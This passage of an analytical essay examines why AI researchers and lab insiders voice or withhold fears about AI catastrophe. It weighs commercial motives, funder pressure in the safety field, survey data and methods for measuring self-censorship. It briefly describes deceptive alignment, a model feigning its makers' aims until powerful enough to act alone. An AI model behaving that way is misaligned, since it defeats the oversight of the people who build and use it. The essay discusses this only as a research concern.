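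Insiders also claim that fear is bad for business. Coxon's post contains a version of this argument, since executives who profited from fear would have no reason to tone it down for journalists. The reaction to Hubinger gives it some support. Many people thought he had made a terrible public-relations mistake by saying Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, and Newport welcomed a call to boycott both companies' products. But a warning that repels voters can still attract investors, so the damage doesn't rule out a commercial benefit.

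Whether insiders who speak could be serving regulatory capture depends on what they ask for. Complicated licensing rules would favour large companies. A halt to the most advanced training would first restrict the few companies that do it, although it might also preserve their lead.

Private conversations are better evidence. If the fear were a performance, employees should sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon describes the reverse. He is only one witness, but a staff member at a top AI company told CNN anonymously that fear of what AI could do kept them up at night. Someone who had recently left another company said that most people in that community would give AI some chance of killing everyone. Unnamed speakers gain no fame from such remarks. Axios reporters had also talked with dozens of insiders over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". This makes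 large-scale deliberate deception unlikely. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that labs attract and promote people who were already afraid, though many researchers outside the labs had given catastrophe a substantial chance in confidential surveys years earlier.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

A hearer can suspect a commercial motive and still learn something from an insider's warning. How much she learns depends on how much more likely insiders are to give the warning if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they would give it if the danger were serious, and a 20 per cent chance if it were not. Hearing the warning should triple her odds that the danger is serious, which would raise a starting probability of 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

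Now suppose she also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that commercial motives would have produced the same warnings whether or not they were true. The two probabilities become 80 and 60 per cent. Hearing the warnings should then raise her odds by only a third, which moves her probability from 5 per cent to less than 7.

She has made no mistake in discounting the testimony heavily. But she would be wrong to treat the commercial motive as evidence that the danger is unreal, because people can have a motive to say something true. She would also be wrong to discount arguments in the same way. Hubinger's reasons for thinking that nobody can yet control a superintelligence are as good or bad as they would be if a stranger had published them.

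A lab employee's pay also makes the direction of her bias hard to guess. If she owns shares, she has reason to exaggerate what the company's models can do and to play down the chance that they will hurt anyone. Saying that AI could kill everyone makes the product sound both powerful and unsafe, so she has a financial reason to say it and another not to. Her job also lets her see unreleased models. An independent professor has less to gain, but he may be judging older systems.

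Irving's case suggests that lab salaries don't explain high estimates, since he came from a government institute and gave a much higher number than Hubinger's minimum. But he is only one person, and he has worked in the industry, so his case isn't conclusive. People who reject the warnings can have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train these models, called the Anthropic chief executive's safety concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Huang owns shares in Nvidia, so anyone who discounts Hubinger's view because of his shares should discount Huang's for the same reason.

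The marketing charge is strictly about a speaker's honesty, not her knowledge. A hearer could think that Hubinger knows more about alignment than almost anyone and still suspect him of saying what suits Anthropic. This suspicion becomes hard to distinguish from quieting when the hearer applies it to everyone who has worked at a lab and disregards any facts about the individual, such as forfeited shares or an unwelcome demand. The hearer is then relying on a stereotype of the technology salesman, and the speaker cannot get her knowledge across whatever she does. Véliz doesn't go nearly that far, since she qualifies her claim with "for some" and "in part".

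### Hypocrites and people who cashed out

Zeteo mocked the employees for staying in their jobs. It suggested that making a plan for alignment was Hubinger's job and that Anna Wang bore some responsibility for "this mess". It also asked what had taken them all so long, holding their earlier silence against them just as they ended it.

Even if the charge of hypocrisy is fair, it shows little about the risk. An engineer at an oil company can be right about climate change. Her conduct does bear on whether she believes what she says, and Coxon addressed this in his thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build the technology first because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (quoted by NDTV). Coxon considers this a "hubristic gamble". It may well be a bad argument, but it explains how someone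 can sincerely fear a technology and still work on it every day.

People who leave face a different complaint. After Robinson's essay appeared, one online commenter proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and have sold, 凤凰网 reports. Another summed up Robinson's message as saying that he had made enough money in AI to talk freely about it. It is reasonable to ask for disclosure, because listeners need the information to decide how much to discount what they hear. The second comment is less reasonable, because Robinson could not have learned what he knew about OpenAI's habits without working there and being paid for it. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error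 is over'*.

An employee who reads these reactions may conclude that no choice will satisfy people. Critics call insiders who stay hypocrites, and say that those who leave after several years waited until they were rich. Coxon left after four months with nothing vested, and critics told him he had no proof. Different people made these complaints, and each might have believed an insider in a different position, but an employee who speaks cannot choose which of them will reply.

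### Politicians and the public

By calling the warnings a "hoax", President Trump accused the people giving them of deceit and so told others that there was no testimony to consider. Of the responses to the insiders, this one comes closest to quieting, especially because he has so much power over what the government does next. He could have reached this verdict after studying the arguments, but the one word doesn't show whether he did. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House also called in the heads of the biggest AI companies and that six firms then promised to "self-police" their development of AI, which is an odd promise to arrange if the danger is a hoax.

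Other politicians took the warning as the insiders intended. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited colleagues to a briefing on the dangers, but he had already been working on legislation, so Coxon's warning doesn't fully explain his actions. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, but Lichtenberg found no comparable political response.

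The public's beliefs are harder to determine. The polls Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. In one, 64 per cent of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. He thinks this resentment made people more willing to listen to Coxon, which is plausible. But the polls did not measure whether people believed AI companies' products could kill them, and someone angry about her power bill may share a post attacking those companies without believing this.

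## Do sceptics about AI risk silence themselves too?

Some sceptics probably do keep quiet, at least in organisations that exist because of concern about AI catastrophe. A sceptic is someone who thinks that catastrophic risk from AI is very small or gets too much attention, or that concern about it is ill-founded. This opinion is common in most of computer science. A quarter of respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. But an AI safety researcher's salary may come from a few donors who think the opposite. Many of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research and whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

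### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-documented case is that of Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes that study threats to human survival, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" of their field. They thought it combined three uncommon beliefs: that there is value in exploring ways of life beyond the human one (transhumanism), that there should be as much well-being in the universe as possible (total utilitarianism), and that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the far future (strong longtermism).

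These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The field's original definition of existential risk included any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what kind of future it ought to have, and they wanted the public to have more say in the resulting policies.

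They also listed the field's donors in a footnote. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. It had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million.

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer (2021) described how colleagues had received the paper she wrote with Kemp. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many responded generously. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures in the movement could make it impossible to get funding from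 it. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people who agreed with the paper thanked them in private and asked not to be named.

Cremer and Kemp were not sceptics about the danger itself. "Of course we should work on x-risk" (existential risk), Cremer wrote in reply to questions, and in their paper they complained that the field was too quick to dismiss the option of stopping dangerous technologies. Their case shows the trouble people could face for questioning the field's assumptions, and someone who thought the whole worry about AI was mistaken might reasonably have expected at least as much.

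### Funders who said they would not mind

Several people with influence over grants replied to the post within days. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help fund in-depth criticism of its ideas. One grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count as "a black mark" in his decisions. Another said that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

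A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, found it inconceivable that the foundation would stop funding an institute with dozens of researchers over one paper. Kemp's institute did not appear in the foundation's grants database, so there seemed to be no funding to cut. He had looked for proof that funders punished critics and had never found any. But he was angry that reviewers had accused the paper's authors of bad intentions.

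Cremer agreed with much of this. Her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would not retaliate, and the senior scholars had given her no convincing reason to think otherwise. She was more troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs had feared retaliation and acted on that fear. A supervisor who expects a funder to take offence can discourage a student from publishing even if the funder would have welcomed the paper, so an assurance from the funder helps only if the supervisor believes it.

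One commenter doubted that anybody had really given such advice, which sounded to him like something "only cartoon villains would say". Another replied that he had heard it several times from different people. The doubter then spoke to Cremer and reported that he had changed his mind. He now accepted that some people with standing in the field had discouraged publication because of funding, though he did not think every part of the movement faced the same pressure. This only partly corroborates Cremer's account, because his information came from her and none of the reviewers gave their own version in the discussion. Her former adviser also vouched for her sincerity, but he had no first-hand knowledge of the reviews.

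Some reviewers may have thought the paper was bad. Commenters complained that it covered too many subjects and skipped obvious replies. One pointed out that it claimed democracies make war less likely but cited work showing only that democracies seldom fight *each other*. Cremer answered that papers closer to the field's orthodoxy never had to meet such a high standard. Cremer and the commenters could both be right, since reviewers can find real faults in a paper and still look harder for them because they dislike its conclusion.

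It later emerged that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's harshest critics, had written an early draft with Kemp. A commenter suggested that this explained the hostility. Cremer replied that the reviewers she had described knew nothing about that draft, and that the paper had since changed completely. But she said that she and Kemp had decided against keeping Torres as a co-author partly because many effective altruists would discount anything with Torres's name on it. She had also wanted a different tone and argument.

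Another commenter thought the episode sounded unpleasant but mostly reasonable, because nobody had forced the authors to do anything and the paper had been published. Someone replied that readers never see the papers whose authors gave in. Cremer later reported that effective altruists had so far been kind to her. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the work as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

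### One researcher before two audiences

Voicing doubt about AI risk can harm a researcher in one setting as much as voicing worry harms her in another. Suppose the conference speaker, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten, submits two applications in the same month.

An AI researcher applies for a university post and a grant. Most of the university's hiring committee don't take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. She tells them that she makes language models more reliable, and when someone asks about long-term risks, she says they deserve some attention. The grant is from an AI safety foundation whose staff put the chance of extinction at about 30 per cent. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its makers' aims until it is powerful enough to act on its own. She thinks this is much less likely than they do. Her application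 proposes a method for detecting deceptively aligned models but leaves out her view that there will probably never be any.

She has not lied, but the committee will think she is less worried than she is, and the foundation will think she is more worried. In Kuran's terms, her private preference is the same both times and only the reputational reward has changed.

A simplified version of his model shows the size of the effect. Let *x* be her real estimate, *A* the audience's estimate and *y* the one she gives. Suppose that her discomfort at disagreeing with the audience grows with the square of *y* − *A*, that her discomfort at being dishonest grows with the square of *y* − *x*, and that she gives the first *w* times as much weight as the second. Her total discomfort is smallest when

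*y* = (*wA* + *x*) / (*w* + 1).

| How much she depends on the audience | Estimate she gives the committee (*A* = 0%) | Estimate she gives the foundation (*A* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*w* = 0) | 10% | 10% |
| Moderately (*w* = 1) | 5% | 20% |
| Heavily (*w* = 3) | 2.5% | 25% |

In practice, people are more likely to leave out an opinion than to adjust the number they report. The model may still explain why a professor with a permanent job can sound equally frank everywhere while her postdoc seems to hold two different views.

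The committee may never have heard a serious argument about extinction and could mistake the researcher's estimate for something else. The foundation's staff have spent years on the subject and would understand her doubt. She fears that they will disagree and give the money to somebody else, so her silence towards them looks more like strategic reticence than smothering in Dotson's sense. However, a doubter can also fail to get uptake. Cremer wrote that anyone who read the paper as an attack on particular scholars had misunderstood it.

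A safety foundation may also be entitled to prefer people who share its concerns. One commenter on Cremer's post compared such a foundation to an animal-rights charity, which can surely favour applicants who care about animals. Another replied that research done only by people who accept an assumption may be a poor guide to the truth. This seems right when the assumption is factual. Caring whether people survive is a value, but the likelihood of deceptive alignment is a factual question that the foundation presumably wants to answer, and it will learn less if applicants hide their doubts.

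### Anonymous doubters, and people whom criticism helped

An anonymous commenter on Cremer's post claimed to share many of her views but to keep quiet in public because "if I do my career will be over". Other users marked the comment down, and one explained that it made strong claims without evidence. The commenter replied that the relevant details would probably reveal who was writing. A critic in this position has to choose between being vague, which makes the testimony hard to believe, and being specific, which removes the protection of anonymity. (The commenter had also called the movement's funders "techbros", which several readers took as an insult, so the hostile reception had more than one cause.)

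Smaller penalties may discourage people too. Another commenter imagined someone with a draft comment that had a 90 per cent chance of scoring +4 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring −1. The expected score is +3.5, so if scores measure usefulness at all, the person should post it. The commenter thought most people would dwell on the possible humiliation and delete the draft, and noted that many users had almost no comments with negative scores.

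Others in the movement think that such fears are exaggerated. A commenter from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, writing under *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, said that the organisation ignored applicants' forum history when hiring. Another commenter, who had criticised a long list of effective altruist organisations, guessed that doing so had been good for them overall. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* attributes most fear of losing funding, among people acting in good faith, to imposter syndrome. None of these remarks is strong evidence about junior doubters, because people whose criticism damaged their careers are less likely to be around to describe it, and attributing strangers' fears to imposter syndrome is guesswork.

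A sceptic inside safety circles may also find that nobody responds to their criticism. According to *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, longtermist organisations receive little public criticism, partly because the people who could evaluate them are their social peers. A commenter there pointed to a well-qualified machine-learning researcher whose critical posts about deceptive alignment had drawn one or two thoughtful replies at best. Although nobody had punished the researcher, a reader with similar doubts could easily conclude that writing them up was a waste of time.

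Much of this evidence dates from before it became common for people in the labs to worry openly. Arguments about donors' influence have continued since. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) is a podcast on the subject, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response to it. First-hand accounts from doubters at frontier labs in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. There may be few such doubters, or they may be comfortable and have little to report, or they may be keeping quiet. When Hubinger and other team leaders at Anthropic talked publicly about extinction in September 2026, a junior colleague who thought they were wrong would have had to contradict senior people to say so. But a company about to go public has obvious reasons to welcome an employee who says its products are safe.

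### Critics who put present harms first

Some sceptics object mainly that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, is among the best known. She left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru says Google fired her. Google says the paper fell short of its standards for publication, and that it declined the conditions she set for staying and accepted her resignation.

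On either account, the dispute was about criticism of a technology that Google was developing, not doubts about extinction. It shows that raising present harms can also be risky for an employee. A commercial lab might dislike Gebru's paper and a safety foundation might dislike her opinion of existential risk, for quite different reasons.

Gebru and other prominent sceptics have continued to say what they think. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also mentions Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". It reports that such critics received wide media coverage but that few academic papers developed their arguments rigorously. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised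 the pause letter, so this criticism did not come from the sceptics' own side. The shortage of papers need not mean that academics were afraid, since someone who thinks a danger is imaginary has little reason to spend a year writing about it.

### Are the two silences alike?

The same mechanism can silence both sceptics and people worried about AI risk, but there is stronger evidence that it has silenced the worried. Lab employees have had to deal with written contracts, large sums in equity and disputed dismissals, and outsiders can check much of this. The evidence for sceptics consists of one detailed account by named authors, who were not quite sceptics, and some anonymous remarks and general impressions. This difference is hard to interpret because journalists have looked much harder for frightened insiders than for doubtful ones.

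Sceptics also face pressure in fewer places. A doubter who leaves a safety organisation can voice her doubts at most university departments or technology companies without much trouble, whereas a researcher who feared extinction in 2015 had few places to go. Inside the safety field, however, the pressure can be intense because there are few funders. If one foundation pays for most of the work in a sceptic's speciality, she can't easily apply elsewhere, and she can rarely tell from a rejection letter whether the foundation disliked her proposal or her views.

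We therefore can't infer much about junior staff from Mitchell's and Clegg's openness, since junior staff may depend on the people they would be contradicting. Surveys would be needed to find out whether junior people hold back more than senior ones. Cremer and Kemp were early in their careers and published under their own names, so junior critics can speak. But Cremer also wrote that they had considered publishing anonymously, and that many of the people who thanked them would not have dared to write the paper.

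## How much self-silencing is there, and what does silence show?

The large surveys of AI researchers cannot show how many keep quiet about AI risk, because they cover what researchers believe but not whether they have told anyone. A direct measurement would need both facts about the same people. *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to measure something close to this with an anonymous questionnaire for junior staff at AI safety organisations about what they withhold at work and why. The post was only a request for respondents, and it had no results attached on 10 September 2026, nearly five months later.

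Results from this questionnaire would help only a little. James-Hartree asked about technical disagreements, basic questions and complaints about the organisation, so someone could report a lot of silence without having hidden a view on catastrophe. The post also described silence as a "systemic failure mode" before asking for replies, which would tend to attract people who had experienced it. To show that the problem is common, James-Hartree cites a 2003 study by Milliken and her colleagues as finding that 85 per cent of employees withheld important information for fear of social consequences. That figure comes from only 40 interviews, and fear was not everyone's reason.

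### What researchers report believing

The indirect evidence comes from opinion surveys. AI Impacts repeated its survey of published AI researchers in October 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 results. The 2024 results did not come out until September 2026. They are described in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

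A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers for their greatest worry instead of a probability. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) gives a full table of the answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a much smaller group how far they agreed with nine statements.

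| | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 | UCL | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 19,874 authors from the same six | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 went into the analysis | More than 4,000 (4%) | 111 (10%) |
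| Question | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | The same | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Agreement or disagreement with each statement |
| Main result | Median 5%, or 10% with one wording | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3.4% named existential risk | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought such risks overstated |

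As in 2022, AI Impacts randomly varied the wording. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists the three versions, one of which covers only the next 100 years. According to Portfolio, the three versions received 1,489 answers in total in 2024. Of these respondents, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Concern may have grown much less than the median, which doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5 and 10. The median can therefore jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 per cent or more grows only from 49 to 51 per cent. In 2023 that share was already between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording.

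### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

Most of the people these researchers contacted never replied. If we assume nothing about the non-respondents, the 2024 survey shows only that about 760 published researchers, just under 4 per cent of those invited, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Any larger claim depends on how closely non-respondents resemble respondents.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that the resemblance is fairly close. The 2023 invitation, like the one in 2016, did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. Some of the bias also lowered the measured level of worry, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates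 were more worried but replied less often than average.

Her best argument is that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, so committed worriers cannot have produced that figure. This is a good defence of the survey as a measure of opinion, but it adds to the doubt about whether respondents had been holding these opinions back, because the questionnaire's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this."

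The survey also misses many of the people whose silence matters most. Frontier labs have published less and less at the six venues, and the survey team thinks lab researchers are probably under-represented, Portfolio reports. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which the publication Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. It asked 103 researchers about AI that improves itself, and 30 per cent thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, that figure could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

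AI Impacts in turn criticises the UCL survey for its 4 per cent response rate, its opaque choice of whom to invite and its apparent exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires. This is one survey team's opinion of another's work, but the low response rate is a real weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, think that surveys like those of AI Impacts hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science by asking for the probability of a catastrophe.

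The 3 per cent figure also depends on how Karanam, who did most of the coding, sorted 3,718 written answers. She put 3.4 per cent of them under "existential risk", but she had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). One answer under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the person who wrote it might well have given AI Impacts a high number. The five categories together cover at most 12 per cent of the answers, which is still a small minority but more than twice the 5.1 per cent about hype.

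Field's sample was small and partly came from his own contacts, including about 20 people he knew on LinkedIn and fellows of a Cambridge programme on AI safety, so we can't infer much about the whole profession from his percentages. But 77 per cent of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A researcher who holds both opinions could sound worried to one colleague and dismissive to another without hiding anything from either.

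### Why 10 per cent and 3 per cent can both be true

AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, and the UCL team asked what worries people most. In a group of 100 researchers, 51 could think AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, while 97 worry more about harm AI is already doing, such as filling the internet with lies. AI Impacts would report a median of 10 per cent from this group, and the UCL team would report that 3 per cent named existential risk.

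The AI Impacts respondents themselves show something like this pattern. In December 2024, 83 per cent of them thought that the easier spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Only 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from 24 kinds of AI risk the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these choices but twentieth in the experts' ratings of severity. The two rankings came from somewhat different groups, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. Even so, people evidently do not choose their worries by severity alone.

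Karanam goes too far when she answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests not", because a researcher can be concerned about extinction but more concerned about something else. Still, 3 per cent is surprisingly low if half the field expects at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most people who thought their house had that chance of being destroyed would mention it first when asked what worried them about living there. Perhaps many respondents would say 10 per cent if pressed but do not worry about it, in which case they are not suppressing much when they talk about misinformation instead.

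### What a silent colleague may believe

People often draw conclusions from what they have not heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). Suppose someone has seen no news today of a war between France and Spain and concludes that there isn't one. Goldberg thinks a conclusion like this can be justified, but only if there are people who would find out about the event and reliably report it. They must also have had enough time to do so, and their reports must be likely to reach the person drawing the conclusion.

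A student in 2015 might have reasoned that if AI could wipe out humanity, her professors would have mentioned it. That reasoning fails if the professors had found grounds for worry but kept them private. It also fails if they had never investigated, which is what Krueger concluded about many of his colleagues. The student couldn't tell which had happened, because she would have heard nothing either way.

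Some simple arithmetic shows how little the silence of a group reveals about its members. Let *c* be the share of researchers who are worried and *s* the probability that a worried researcher speaks publicly about it. Suppose also that nobody pretends to be worried. In a group of 100 with *c* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.25, there are 40 worried people, of whom 10 speak and 30 keep quiet. The other 60 are not worried, so 90 people in all express no worry, and a third of those are hiding one. In general, the share of the group that voices worry is *cs*, and the worried share of the silent is

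*c*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *cs*).

Very different groups can look the same from outside:

| Share worried (*c*) | Chance that a worried person speaks (*s*) | Share voicing worry (*cs*) | Worried share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 78% |

If *v* is the share that voices worry, the formula becomes (*c* − *v*) / (1 − *v*). An observer who knows only *v* can conclude only that at least that share of people are worried. To learn more, she needs an independent estimate of *c*, the share who are worried, and confidential surveys are the obvious source.

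The surveys give very different values of *c*, depending on what counts as worry. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 3 per cent of AI researchers had spoken publicly of their fear of catastrophe. If everyone who puts the risk at 10 per cent or more counts as worried, *c* is about 0.51, so only one worried researcher in 17 has spoken, and about half of the silent researchers are worried. If only those who name existential risk as their greatest worry count, *c* is about 0.03, so everyone who is worried has spoken and there is no self-silencing. People who disagree about how much self-silencing there is may therefore just be using different definitions of worry.

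The formula also leaves out people who publicly dismiss the risk. Suppose that in the group with 40 worried researchers, half of the other 60 say openly that the fear is overblown. A listener then hears 30 dismissals and 10 warnings, and may conclude that researchers dismiss the risk by three to one. But half of the 60 researchers she hasn't heard from are worried. In an AI safety organisation the distortion could go the other way, since doubters there have more reason to keep quiet.

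Another reason public debate is a poor sample of opinion is that someone chooses who gets to speak. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. We cannot infer from these counts whether AI researchers as a whole lean towards pessimism, because Fridman picks his guests and one talkative guest can supply several conclusions. Koçak and colleagues also warn that what people argue in public may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions.

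They also found that speakers gave slightly more premises for pessimistic conclusions than for optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47 across all the topics they studied. They suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, voicing a worry takes more effort than dismissing one, which alone would lower *s* a little. But the difference is small, and pessimistic conclusions may need more steps.

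By late 2026 AI researchers had publicly expressed fear, so nobody could cite their silence as evidence that they weren't afraid. The same weakness affects the newly tempting inference that if many people at the frontier labs thought the danger exaggerated, some of them would have said so. The formula shows this when *c* is the share of doubters.

### How researchers could measure it

An experiment could estimate how much publicity changes what people are willing to say. Suppose a survey team randomly divides AI researchers into two groups and asks everyone for their p(doom). It promises one group anonymity and tells the other that it will publish each answer beside the respondent's name. If 40 per cent of the anonymous group and 25 per cent of the named group give a figure of at least 10 per cent, publicity has lowered the share who do so by 15 percentage points. The team would have to calculate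 these shares out of everyone it invited, because a researcher who declines to answer under her own name is also keeping quiet.

Such a gap would not show that people find extinction especially hard to discuss, because most people never publish most of their opinions, and some dislike seeing their names in print. The team could run the same experiment with a more mundane question, such as how much electricity data centres will use in 2035. If publicity changes those answers just as much, the silence about extinction needs no special explanation.

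Lab employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if the survey arrives by work email. A list experiment protects them better. Suppose a team surveys 1,000 employees and shows half of them four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have lived in more than two countries". They report how many of the four are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I have kept quiet at work about a fear that AI could cause a catastrophe." If the first half average 1.9 and the second half 2.2, about 30 per cent of the second half must have counted the extra statement. Nobody, including the survey team, knows who they were. (The exception is someone who answers "five", so the team should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person.)

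This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the answers in each half have a standard deviation of 1, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 42 per cent. In a safety organisation with 60 employees, the margin of error would be about 50 percentage points in each direction, so the method is useless in workplaces small enough for colleagues to guess who gave an unusual answer.

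Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to protect respondents. In one version, each employee rolls a die that nobody else can see. She answers "yes" if she rolls a one and "no" if she rolls a six, whatever the truth is. On any other roll, she answers honestly about whether she has kept quiet about such a fear. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)*p*, so 30 per cent answering "yes" implies that 20 per cent have kept quiet. An employer who got hold of the answers would learn little about any one person, since only about 17 of every 30 people who said "yes" would really have kept quiet. The method fails if people don't follow the instructions, and some may refuse to say "yes" to an embarrassing question even when they roll a one.

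A team could also use either method to look for sceptics, by replacing the fear of catastrophe with a doubt about it. Neither method would reveal why people had kept quiet. Someone who thought her colleagues would misunderstand her, someone saving her influence for a later decision and someone who never found the right moment would all give the same answer. The team would need interviews or further questions to tell them apart, which would remove some of the protection.

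Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 professors to find conclusions that the profession treats as taboo. They then asked 470 professors how confident they were that each of ten such conclusions was true, and how much they censored themselves. For each conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those with more confidence in the taboo conclusions reported more self-censorship, so anyone who judged the profession's opinion from its public statements would underestimate support for those conclusions. This is the same distortion as in the group where dismissive people spoke more readily than worried people.

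Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, although Granovetter would have expected tenure to make speaking easier. If this holds in computer science, job security alone would not make worried or doubtful academics much more outspoken. However, the study relies on people's own accounts of their silence. Some may have hidden it from the survey too, and others may have exaggerated it because they like to think their opinions are dangerous. A similar study of AI researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each respondent's confidential estimate of the risk with their public talks, papers and posts, if the respondent consented. It could also ask respondents to guess what share of their colleagues put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If the typical guess was 15 per cent and the true share was 51 per cent, that would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

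## Does muting a worry about AI meet Dotson's three conditions?

Some people who mute a worry about AI probably come close to meeting Dotson's conditions, while others are silent for reasons that have little to do with their audience. Two invented speakers show the difference. In autumn 2014 a researcher applies for a university post. She thinks that AI more capable than people could kill everyone, but she tells the hiring committee only that she wants to make learning systems reliable. In early 2024 an employee leaves a frontier lab because she thinks the company is reckless about the same danger. To keep her vested equity, she signs a non-disparagement agreement like the one OpenAI then used, and she says nothing in public.

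Dotson's three conditions are that the testimony is risky, that the audience has shown incompetence, and that this incompetence comes from pernicious ignorance. Warman argues that smothering is the best explanation of a silence when all three hold and fit the speaker's reported reasons. On this approach, the silence may not count as smothering if something else, such as money, explains it better.

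### What could hearers wrongly believe?

The risk in Dotson's first condition is that hearers who misunderstand will form harmful false beliefs. An applicant who expects the committee to laugh at her or hire somebody else fears something different. The committee could understand her perfectly and still turn her down because it thinks research on extinction is a poor use of a salary.

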